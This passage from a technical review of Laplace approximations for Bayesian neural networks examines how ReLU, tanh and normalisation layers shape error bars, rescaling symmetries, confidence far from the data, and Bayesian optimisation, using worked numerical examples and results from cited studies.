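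Many current networks have smooth activations. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, call them the norm in modern architectures. Of the image classifiers they tested, ViT-Base and DeiT3 use GELU, EVA-02 and EfficientNet use SiLU, and the older ResNet101 uses ReLU. Switching from ReLU need not reduce accuracy. Dauphin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ReLU and with GELU, and both versions reached 76.8%. But switching a trained ReLU network means retraining it, and avoiding retraining is one of the main attractions of Laplace's method.

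### Experimental evidence

The most direct comparison is still between Foong and colleagues' two plots of the sine data, where the error band has steps with ReLU and is smooth with tanh. They reported no scores for linearised Laplace with ReLU, so we cannot judge from the plots how much the jumps harm predictions.

Two other comparisons of ReLU with tanh treat only the last layer as uncertain, so their error bars could not jump for the reason derived here. Foong and colleagues refer to similar behaviour in the first, *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* (2015). In that paper, Snoek, Rippel and colleagues found that ReLU gave very poor uncertainty estimates and tanh gave realistic ones, which they attributed to ReLU's unbounded output. The second is *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026).

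*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) compares activation functions using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which doesn't linearise the network. Most of the functions fitted the data about equally well but gave very different uncertainty estimates, and none was best everywhere. Sigmoid and tanh were the most persistently overconfident even though both are smooth, so smoothness does not ensure good error bars. The argument that softplus, GELU and SiLU improve linearised Laplace rests on the derivation, since none of these experiments compares them with ReLU under that method.

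## Same function, different error bars: rescaling a ReLU unit

The size of the jump at a kink depends on the scale of the unit's weights, even when that scale has no effect on the function. For any positive c, ReLU satisfies max(0, ca) = c·max(0, a). Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c therefore multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c undoes the change. The network still computes the same function, but its Jacobian with respect to the parameters changes, and so do its error bars.

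### The worked example at three scales

In the one-unit network with a kink at x = 1 and training inputs 0 and 2, rescaling gives w₁ = c, b₁ = −c and w₂ = 2/c. Where the unit is on, the Jacobian is

J(x) = (2x/c, 2/c, c(x − 1), 1)

The table gives the predictive variance, again with α = 1 and a noise variance of 0.1.

| Input x | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| just left of the kink | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
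| just right of the kink | 3.34 | 1.19 | 1.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 2 (training input) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 3.50 | 1.36 | 1.31 |

More extreme scales change the variance more. Just to the right of the kink, it is 80 at c = 0.1 and 0.17 at c = 10.

The prior causes this because it gives each parameter the same variance, 1/α, however strongly that parameter affects the output. At c = 0.5 the outgoing weight is 4, so a given change in b₁ moves the output twice as far as at c = 1, yet is just as likely under the prior. If the data alone determined every parameter, the change in the covariance would exactly cancel the change in the Jacobian. The variance hardly changes at the training input x = 2, where the data outweigh the prior.

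An exact Bayesian calculation would avoid this problem because it averages over all the rescaled versions, so its result doesn't depend on which one training found.

### How weight decay fixes the scale

At an exact mode, c is not arbitrary. Let A be the sum of the squares of a unit's incoming weights and bias, and B the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights. Rescaling leaves the data term of the loss unchanged and turns the unit's share of the weight-decay penalty into

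c²A + B/c²

This is smallest when the two terms are equal. At a mode with the same α for all parameters, each unit's incoming and outgoing weights therefore balance, which for a single input and output means

w₁² + b₁² = w₂²

In the example, this happens at c ≈ 1.19, where the variance just to the right of the kink is 1.08. The balance doesn't depend on α, so tuning a single α after training doesn't change it.

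However, training may never reach this balance. The data term is constant along the rescaling, so its gradient has no component in that direction. Without weight decay, gradient descent with small steps leaves w₁² + b₁² − w₂² almost unchanged from initialisation. Weight decay shrinks this difference, but with a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay coefficient of 10⁻⁴, halving it takes about 350,000 steps. If training stops earlier, the network keeps much of its initial imbalance, so its error bars partly reflect the scale of its initial weights.

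### Straight lines and curves in parameter space

Roy and colleagues treat rescaling as one case of reparameterisation, a change of parameters that leaves the function unchanged, or at least its values at the training inputs. Their first example is a network with one ReLU unit and no biases, where the parameter settings that give the same function lie on a curve. They show that the Laplace covariance generally differs between points on such a curve, as in the table above.

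Rescaling is also an example of the unconstrained directions to which they attribute sampled Laplace's bad fits. In the worked example, the rescaling curve leaves θ* in the direction (1, −1, −2, 0), along which the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1. If one adds t times this vector to θ*, the linearised network's output stays the same, but the original network's output to the right of the kink becomes

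2(1 − t²)(x − 1)

for t between −1 and 1. One standard deviation corresponds to t = 0.41 and lowers the output at x = 2 from 2 to 1.67. Two standard deviations lower it to 0.67. The output would have stayed at 2 if the step had followed the curve.

Roy and colleagues conclude that linearised Laplace is invariant to infinitesimal reparameterisations. This invariance applies only to small movements around a single θ*, so the error bars at c = 0.5 and c = 2 can still differ.

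To follow the curves, they measure the length of a small parameter step by how much it changes the training predictions. For regression, the squared length of a step ε is proportional to εᵀGε. They prove that two settings are at distance zero exactly when a path connects them along which no training prediction changes. Their proposed method, Laplace diffusion, replaces a single draw from the Gaussian with a random walk:

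1. Start at θ*.
2. Find the leading eigenvalues and eigenvectors of G at the current parameters.
3. Take a small random step along those eigenvectors, with larger steps where the eigenvalues are smaller.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then run the original network with the final parameters.

The walk recomputes G after every step, so it can adapt as the constrained directions change. It takes no steps in free directions. Roy and colleagues also describe a walk that moves only in free directions. They prove that its predictions have zero variance at the training inputs and positive variance at any new input whose output can change while the training predictions stay fixed.

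The theory has two limitations for ReLU networks. First, the proofs assume that the Jacobian changes at a limited rate as the parameters move, which Roy and colleagues call potentially their most unrealistic assumption. It fails when a ReLU unit switches on. Second, the invariance concerns the training predictions, and the scale can still matter elsewhere. In the worked example, with α left out of the step, the first step adds 9% more variance at c = 2 than at c = 1 just to the right of the kink.

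### Results for Laplace diffusion

On handwritten digits, sampled Laplace had an accuracy of 14.6%, linearised Laplace 92.6% and the diffusion 98.7%. The next table gives results for a ResNet with about 270,000 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how well each method distinguishes CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers.

| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Detection of unfamiliar images |
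|---|---|---|---|
| Plain trained network | 91.3% | 0.333 | 0.878 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 89.9% | 0.343 | 0.868 |
| Laplace diffusion | 88.9% | 0.403 | 0.862 |
| Linearised Laplace | 86.3% | 0.614 | 0.854 |
| Sampled Laplace | 71.7% | 0.997 | 0.599 |

The diffusion performs far better than sampled Laplace, even though both predict with the original network. This supports the argument that the straight-line Gaussian causes the bad fits. But the plain network outperforms all the Laplace methods on all three measures, so the experiment gives little practical reason to use the diffusion on this task.

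The comparison with linearised Laplace is also less favourable to the diffusion than it looks. Roy and colleagues tuned α for sampled Laplace and used the same value for linearised Laplace and the diffusion. This isolates the effect of the method, but a value chosen to make sampled Laplace work may not suit linearised Laplace. On Fashion-MNIST, their main table lists a negative log-likelihood of 0.001 for the diffusion, which is impossible at the stated accuracy of 90.6% because the wrong answers alone would contribute at least 0.065.

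The diffusion also takes more computation, because each sample needs new eigenvectors at every step. Roy and colleagues used 2,000 Lanczos iterations for the digit classifier and 5,000 for the ResNet. Diagonal or Kronecker-factored matrices would need less computation, but they do not preserve the free directions the argument depends on.

### Normalisation layers

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which allow a similar rescaling even without ReLU. A normalisation layer subtracts the mean from its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. Layer norm computes these statistics across the units of a layer for one example, and batch norm computes them for each unit across a batch of examples. Multiplying all the weights that feed into such a layer by k > 0 multiplies its inputs and their standard deviation by k, so the layer's output stays the same without any change to the other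 weights.

As Antorán and colleagues point out, the loss with weight decay therefore has no minimum. Shrinking the normalised weights always reduces the penalty, but they cannot reach zero because the layer would then have to divide by zero. So the balance that fixes c at an exact mode of a ReLU network does not exist here.

In practice, the training settings determine k. The gradient of the data term is perpendicular to the normalised weights, so each step slightly increases their norm, while weight decay reduces it. The scale at which the two effects balance depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of the decay. These settings should not affect a given function's uncertainty, but they change the Jacobian, whose entries for the normalised weights are proportional to 1/k. With α fixed, doubling k quarters the variance from an unconstrained direction among these weights.

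Choosing a single α by the marginal likelihood does not solve the problem. The normalised weights would need a prior precision proportional to 1/k², but the other weights, such as those of the output layer, keep their scale and need the same precision as before. Antorán and colleagues showed this with a small network on a one-dimensional regression problem, where changing k changed the error bars even after they retuned α.

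They therefore recommend a separate α for each group of normalised weights. Maximising the marginal likelihood then gives that group a precision proportional to 1/k², which cancels the change in the Jacobian, and they prove that the error bars no longer depend on k. They also recommend choosing α using the weights at the minimum of the linearised loss. This second correction is always needed with normalisation layers, because the trained weights cannot be a minimum however long training lasts.

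If every layer before a linear output layer is normalised, the linearised network also has a simpler form. Scaling the normalised weights has no effect on the output, and the output is proportional to the output-layer weights. Hence J(x)θ* = f(x, θ*), and the two constant terms in the expansion cancel:

f_lin(x, θ) = f(x, θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*) = J(x)θ

### What the two corrections achieved

The next table gives test negative log-likelihoods. "Corrected" means that α was chosen using the weights at the linearised minimum instead of the trained weights. The first three networks classify handwritten digits. The U-Net reconstructs images of Japanese characters, and its scores can be negative because a probability density can exceed one. The ResNet-50 classifies CIFAR-10 photographs.

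| Network | Uncorrected, one α | Uncorrected, separate α | Corrected, one α | Corrected, separate α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, layer norm | 0.310 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Convolutional network, batch norm | 0.253 | 0.205 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Small ResNet, batch norm | 0.252 | 0.236 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| U-Net, group norm | −1.164 | −1.703 | −1.793 | −2.240 |
| ResNet-50, batch norm | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

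In the three networks with batch norm, most of the improvement comes from correcting the weights, and separate precisions then add at most a further 0.003. Both changes help considerably on the U-Net, while either change alone is enough for the transformer. The theoretical case for separate precisions is stronger than the evidence from classifiers, possibly because ordinary training gives the weights a scale for which a single α is adequate.

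Some of the gain also depends on solving the linearised problem well. For the ResNet-50 with batch norm, the simple and full forms of the linearised network should give the same result, but with one α the full form reached only 0.190, compared with 0.112 for the simple form. Antorán and colleagues attribute the difference to more stable optimisation.

Batch norm normalises each unit separately, so the theory calls for one α per unit. In their tests, using one per unit worked no better than using one per layer. They suspect this is because the weights within a layer end up at similar scales.

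### Can the same remedy work for ReLU?

Antorán and colleagues also mention the rescaling of ReLU layers, but they expect it to cause little trouble in practice because weight decay ensures that a mode exists. A separate precision for each layer would help when training stops far from the balance. In the worked example, dividing the precision of w₁ and b₁ by c² and multiplying that of w₂ by c² gives a variance of 1.19 just to the right of the kink for every c. But in a larger network each unit can have its own c, and one α per layer cannot correct for all of them.

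*Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel* (2022) removes the dependence by making each parameter's changes proportional to its trained value. The Jacobian entry for parameter i is then multiplied by θᵢ*, and the factors of c cancel. For the worked example, where the unit is on, this gives

(2x, −2, 2(x − 1), 0)

With a prior variance of 1 on the relative changes, the variance jumps at the kink from zero on the left to 2.02 just to the right, for every c. The variance on the left is zero because the output bias is zero at θ*, and a relative change leaves that bias at zero. The error bars no longer depend on scale, but they are still discontinuous, and they can omit uncertainty that the ordinary prior would include.

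### Smooth activations

Rescaling a single unit can leave the network's function exactly unchanged with ReLU and leaky ReLU, but not with tanh, softplus, GELU or SiLU. Reversing the signs of all the incoming and outgoing weights of a tanh unit also leaves the function unchanged. This only reverses the signs of some Jacobian entries, so the error bars stay the same if all parameters have the same α. Swapping two hidden units doesn't change the error bars either, for a similar reason.

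A smooth activation can still approximately have the ReLU symmetry. If we replace ReLU with softplus at β = 100 in the worked example, the outputs of the networks with c = 0.5 and c = 1 never differ by more than 0.014, but their variances at x = 1.1 are 2.68 and 0.98.

The other problems do not depend on ReLU. Normalisation layers allow weights to be rescaled without changing the network's function, whatever the activation. Any network with more parameters than constraints from the data can have curved families of parameter settings that give identical training predictions. Some networks also allow exact rescaling because of how their weights are combined. In LoRA, for example, multiplying one of an adapter's two thin matrices by c and dividing the other by c leaves their product unchanged. Laplace-LoRA's error bars can therefore depend on how training divides the scale between the two matrices,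 even in a language model with smooth activations.

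## Far from the data: ReLU error bars grow, tanh error bars level off

As the input moves away from the training data, a ReLU network's error bars usually widen without limit, while a tanh network's level off at a fixed width. Both results follow from how the network's Jacobian changes with the input.

### Growth with ReLU

Take the one-unit network with its kink at x = 1 and training inputs 0 and 2, again with α = 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. To the right of the kink, its output is 2(x − 1) and its Jacobian is

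J(x) = (2x, 2, x − 1, 1)

Two entries grow in proportion to x, so the predictive variance is a quadratic:

variance = 1.18x² − 4.63x + 4.64

Far to the right, each further unit of x adds 2 to the mean and about 1.09 to the standard deviation. To the left of the kink, the standard deviation is 0.30 everywhere. The error bar at x = −1,000 is as narrow as the one at the training input x = 0, which is hard to justify.

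Depth does not change the argument. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is a linear function plus a constant within each. If we multiply an input x by a growing factor δ, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There the output is

f(δx) = δ·uᵀx + c

where the slope vector u and the constant c depend on the parameters. The derivatives of this expression with respect to the parameters grow in proportion to δ, so the variance grows in proportion to δ². The exception is a direction in which every unit of some layer is off, as on the left of the example. Then the mean and the variance are both flat.

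Leaky ReLU, softplus, GELU and SiLU share this growth, because far from zero they are all close to straight lines.

The rate at which the error bars grow also depends on the arbitrary scale of each unit. Rescaling the example by c = 0.5 raises the growth rate from 1.09 to 1.82 per unit of x. Pal and Rai remove this dependence by rescaling every unit to a standard balance between incoming and outgoing weights before fitting the Gaussian.

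### Saturation with tanh

If we replace ReLU with tanh and keep the weights, the Jacobian becomes

J(x) = (2xs, 2s, tanh(x − 1), 1)

where s = 1 − tanh²(x − 1) is the slope of tanh. The slope shrinks exponentially, much faster than x grows, so the first two entries vanish. The Jacobian tends to (0, 0, 1, 1) on the right and (0, 0, −1, 1) on the left, and the variance tends to 1.39 and 0.62.

| Input x | ReLU mean | ReLU standard deviation | tanh mean | tanh standard deviation |
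|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0 | 0.30 | −2.00 | 0.79 |
| 2 (training input) | 2 | 0.32 | 1.52 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.17 | 1.93 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 18 | 8.73 | 2.00 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 198 | 106 | 2.00 | 1.18 |

In a network with one hidden layer of H tanh units, only the output weights and the output bias contribute to the variance far from the data. Each of these parameters has a variance of at most 1/α and a derivative of at most 1 in size, so the variance of the output cannot exceed (H + 1)/α. In deeper tanh networks, the first layer's outputs settle at −1 or 1, so the later layers receive a constant input and the variance also levels off.

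With several inputs, tanh error bars can keep growing in some directions. If a tanh unit has zero weight on the second input, changing only that input does not saturate the unit. The derivative of the unit's output with respect to that weight then grows without limit as the input grows, and so can the variance. Few directions have this property exactly, but in directions close to them the error bars level off only very far from the data.

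### Why the growth helps classification

A plain ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident far from the data because its logit grows linearly with distance. Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because a logit divided by a constant still grows. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved that a Gaussian over the weights prevents this overconfidence in two-class problems. They used the probit approximation, which divides the logit f by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the logit's variance. Far from the data, f and √v both grow linearly, so their ratio tends to a constant and the confidence (the probability of the predicted class) tends to a limit below one.

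If the ReLU outputs in the table were logits, the plain network's confidence at x = 10 would be 0.99999998. Including the error bar would lower it to 0.96, and this lower confidence would approach 0.95 further out. A plain tanh network is less overconfident far from the data because its logit is bounded. In the example, its confidence levels off at 0.88, and including the error bar lowers that to 0.83.

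For a Gaussian over all the weights, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig bound the limit as follows:

confidence far away ≤ 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴮ), with B = ‖u‖ / (m·√(πλ/8))

Here m is the smallest singular value of the matrix of derivatives of u with respect to the parameters, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. A Gaussian over the last layer alone is enough for a similar bound, with

B = ‖w‖ / √(πλ/8)

where w now stands for the last layer's weights. The last-layer bound has a short proof. If φ is the vector of features entering the last layer, the logit is at most ‖w‖·‖φ‖ in size and its variance is at least λ‖φ‖². The length of φ then cancels from the ratio.

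This proof doesn't require the input to be far from the data, so the last-layer bound also holds at the training examples. If the averaged confidence on any training example is 0.99, the bound must be at least 0.99. The bound also weakens as data accumulate, because λ = 1/(λ_max + α), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the last layer's Gauss–Newton matrix. With ‖w‖ = 1, α = 1 and λ_max = 100, the bound is 0.9999999. The theorem therefore keeps the limiting confidence below one but doesn't guarantee that it is low.

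The prior strongly affects the actual limit. Kristiadi and colleagues show that a smaller α lowers confidence far from the training data, but also at and around it. They used images of random noise as well as validation data to choose α, because validation data lie close to the training data and cannot settle this trade-off alone.

### What happened on images

They first tested last-layer Laplace on pairs of easily confused classes, using noise images with every pixel multiplied by 100. For two CIFAR-10 classes, average confidence on the noise was 98.9% for the plain network, 97.6% with temperature scaling and 50.6% with Laplace, where 50% is ideal. But Laplace also reduced average confidence on ordinary test photographs from 96.3% to 76.4%.

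The theory covers at most two classes, but the next experiment used more. The table gives the average confidence, in percent, on noise images multiplied by 2,000. The diagonal and Kronecker versions covered all layers and averaged predictions over 20 parameter draws.

| Training images | Ideal | Plain network | Last layer | Diagonal | Kronecker factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 84.9 | 55.6 |
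| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 98.7 | 17.4 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| House numbers | 10 | 98.7 | 27.5 | 60.8 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 99.5 | 5.9 | 41.5 | 37.1 |

Kristiadi and colleagues write that all the Laplace versions performed well far from the data, but the last-layer version clearly failed on the digits. The other results are partly due to the tuning, since α was chosen using noise images and the test images were enlarged noise.

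The gains were small on ordinary unfamiliar images, which are much closer to the training data. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on recognising house numbers as unfamiliar, the plain network scored 95.8, last-layer Laplace 96.4 and Laplace with Kronecker factors 94.8. Behaviour at infinity is therefore a poor guide to how well a method detects the unfamiliar inputs that a classifier usually receives.

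### Adding infinitely many features

In their 2021 paper *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig returned to the problem that a confidence limit below one can still be too high. When they enlarged test images by factors of up to 100, last-layer Laplace did not reach the ideal confidence and again did worst on handwritten digits.

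A ReLU network has a finite number of units. Beyond the last kink, no new unit switches on, so the variance can only grow quadratically, which is just enough to cancel the growth of the mean. One remedy is to add ReLU features whose kinks continue outwards forever.

For a single positive input, suppose the kinks are a distance h apart, starting at zero, and give each feature an independent random output weight with mean zero and variance ρh. A feature with its kink at k contributes ρh(x − k)² to the variance at x. As h shrinks to zero, the sum over all kinks between 0 and x becomes an integral:

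extra variance = ρ ∫₀ˣ (x − k)² dk = ρx³/3

A mirrored set of features covers negative inputs. With several inputs, the method averages this quantity over them. The extra features have mean zero, so the trained network's predictions stay the same. The standard deviation now grows as x^1.5 while the logit still grows as x, so the ratio of the logit to the standard deviation falls to zero. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig prove that, under the probit approximation, the probability of each of the C classes then approaches 1/C.

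The extra variance is tiny near the origin, so if the data are centred there, one can add it to the variance of an already fitted network without further training or matrix inversion. But how soon the correction takes effect depends on the constant ρ. In the one-unit example, ρ = 0.001 adds only 0.003 to the variance at x = 2. The confidence is still 0.93 at x = 1,000 and falls to 0.54 only at x = 1,000,000.

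The full method also adds such features to the network's hidden layers so that it takes effect closer to the data. Kristiadi and colleagues measured the share of unfamiliar images the classifier accepted when its threshold let through 95% of familiar ones. With ρ tuned on synthetic noise images, the extension reduced this share from 24.8% to 3.6% for handwritten digits and from 29.8% to 24.2% for CIFAR-10, but slightly worsened calibration on familiar images. Tuning on validation likelihood alone avoided most of that worsening and still reduced the share to 3.9% for the digits, but only to 29.6% for CIFAR-10.

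### Why the growth hurts a search

In Bayesian optimisation, the kind of search for which Kristiadi and colleagues used linearised Laplace, a formula called the acquisition function combines the model's mean and error bar to choose the next input. A common choice when maximising is

a(x) = mean + β · standard deviation

where a larger β puts more weight on exploring uncertain inputs. With ReLU both terms are eventually linear in the distance. If their sum rises in any direction, the formula has no maximum, and an unbounded search chooses inputs ever further away. Kristiadi and colleagues pointed out this problem in their 2023 study of linearised Laplace. A falling mean does not necessarily stop it. If the one-unit network had an output weight of −2, its mean would fall by 2 per unit of x, but a(x) would still rise for any β above 1.84.

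Expected improvement, another popular acquisition function, is even more vulnerable. It is the average amount by which a new result would beat the best one so far, with worse results counting as zero. When minimising, it equals

s · [γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)], with γ = (best value so far − mean) / s

where s is the standard deviation, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of a standard normal variable. With ReLU, γ tends to a constant, and the bracket is positive for every γ. Expected improvement therefore grows with s in every direction in which the error bars grow, however quickly the predicted values get worse.

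In the one-unit example, suppose we are minimising and the best value so far is 0, found at x = 0. Trying x = 0 again has an expected improvement of 0.12. At x = 100 the network predicts 198, which is much worse, but the expected improvement is 1.3 because the standard deviation is 106. At x = 1,000 the expected improvement is about 14.

With tanh, the acquisition function levels off along with the mean and the error bar. In the tanh version of the example, with β = 2, a(x) rises by only 0.02 from x = 5 to infinity, though the search may still choose a distant input.

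Snoek and colleagues chose tanh in 2015 after finding that ReLU made the search explore too much. They had scaled all inputs to between 0 and 1, so the error bars were too wide even within a bounded region. They also suggested keeping ReLU in the earlier layers and using tanh only in the last hidden layer. This is enough to bound the features, and therefore the variance of their last-layer model.

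The tanh system performed about as well as a Gaussian process on two standard test functions. It had a second safeguard, a bowl-shaped prior mean centred on the search region, which makes inputs near the edges look worse when minimising. In principle, a bowl could also keep a search with a ReLU model from moving ever farther out, because a mean that rises quadratically eventually outgrows a standard deviation that rises linearly.

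Kristiadi and colleagues recommend setting limits on the inputs and starting from random points spread across the allowed region. Both reduce how far the model has to extrapolate. They call this a partial fix. They suggest other activation functions, or a search that stays close to inputs already tried, as possible solutions, but they don't test either.

### How much it matters for each task

In classification, the growth of ReLU error bars is an advantage and gives little reason to abandon ReLU. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* also counts last-layer Laplace, which has no jumps, among the most practical versions. But a limit below one on confidence far from the data does not guarantee good probabilities nearby. Kristiadi and colleagues tested how well ReLU networks jointly predicted sets of labels on seven artificial problems with two inputs and two classes.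 Lower scores were better, and random guessing scored 1. The plain network scored 0.39, better than two Laplace versions, which scored 0.57 and 0.64. The researchers had no explanation for this result.

ReLU is usually workable when the search is bounded, because the bounds also limit the error bars. Kristiadi and colleagues' good results with a three-layer ReLU network all came from bounded problems, each starting with 20 random inputs. In the search for a 784-pixel image, the standard Gaussian process did no better than random search.

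Other researchers have found no general advantage for tanh. Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, tested linearised Laplace with three layers of 128 tanh units, and it performed poorly on artificial problems with a single objective. It did slightly better with two layers of 50 ReLU units, but that network differed in size as well as activation. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the better activation depended on the problem. On problems with many inputs, some of the study's best results came from infinitely wide ReLU networks, whose prior variance also grows quadratically. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) likewise reports no clear consensus between tanh and ReLU.

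The newest comparison, *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, slightly favours tanh. It used networks with a Bayesian last layer to search fixed lists of molecules and materials. The average gap between the best candidate found and the true best was 0.39 with tanh and 0.58 with ReLU, but calibration error was 0.30 for both. By default, the search chose candidates by predicted mean alone, so the better result with tanh may not come from better error bars. On one of the materials problems, using the error bars to guide the search increased the gap from 0.88 to 6.13.

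ReLU is still used for such searches. *Target-Aware Bandit Allocation for Scalable Surrogate Optimization in Chemical Space* (2026) combines a ReLU network, last-layer Laplace and the mean-plus-uncertainty formula to choose molecules from a library. A finite library keeps the search bounded, but growing error bars can still bias it towards molecules with unusually large feature values.

ReLU is most clearly unsuitable when the search is unbounded. The problem follows from the formulas, so it remains however well one trains the network or tunes α, and solving it requires changing the activation, the prior mean or the search rule. The evidence is mostly theoretical, since the experiments described here all used bounded regions or finite lists.

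For regression with few inputs, the choice of activation depends on how one uses the error bars. Kristiadi and colleagues trained networks of 50 ReLU units on up to 200 examples from four UCI datasets, and Laplace's method could give better test likelihoods than an ensemble of five networks. But average scores are a poor guide to the shape of the error band. Someone who plots the band against a single input will want a smooth activation, because any jumps will be visible.

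Extrapolation is difficult with either activation. A tanh network trained on the concrete samples aged up to three months would eventually give error bars that level off, so they would be the same at ten years as at a hundred. A ReLU network's error bars would usually be about ten times as wide at a hundred years as at ten. The data don't support either pattern. For a smooth function of two inputs, a standard Gaussian process may be a better choice than a neural network. *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* reports that a Gaussian process came within 0.07 of the optimum on one such function, compared with 0.43 for the best neural network.
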